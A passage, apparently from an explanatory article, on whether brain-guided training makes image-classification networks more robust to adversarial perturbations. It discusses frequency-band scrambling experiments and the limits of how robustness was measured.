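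Then they tried to produce the robustness without brain data. They scrambled everything outside a chosen band in 30% or 50% of the training images, so that new networks would learn to rely on that band. Networks that relied more on the medium band became less robust, despite the near-perfect correlation. Relying on coarse patterns improved robustness slightly, but much less than brain guidance did, even though it changed the networks' use of detail far more. Combining the two bands also made networks less robust than the baseline.

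This is a much better test than a correlation, and it counts against the explanation that Machiraju and colleagues proposed, at least for networks guided by brain scans. It doesn't establish how robust those networks are, because Shao and colleagues summarised robustness as the area under a curve of accuracy at different perturbation limits, and relied on PGD and FGSM without a gradient-free check.

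They suggested that the benefit comes from how a network arranges its representations of images, with each category forming a compact group that is easy to separate from the others. In their earlier work, teaching a network only the coarse outline of the human arrangement reproduced the benefit qualitatively. The pixel-similarity result is consistent with this, because targets of roughly 1, 0 and −1 worked as well as detailed similarities from mouse cortex. If a coarse arrangement is enough, developers may get the same modest gain without recording from a brain.
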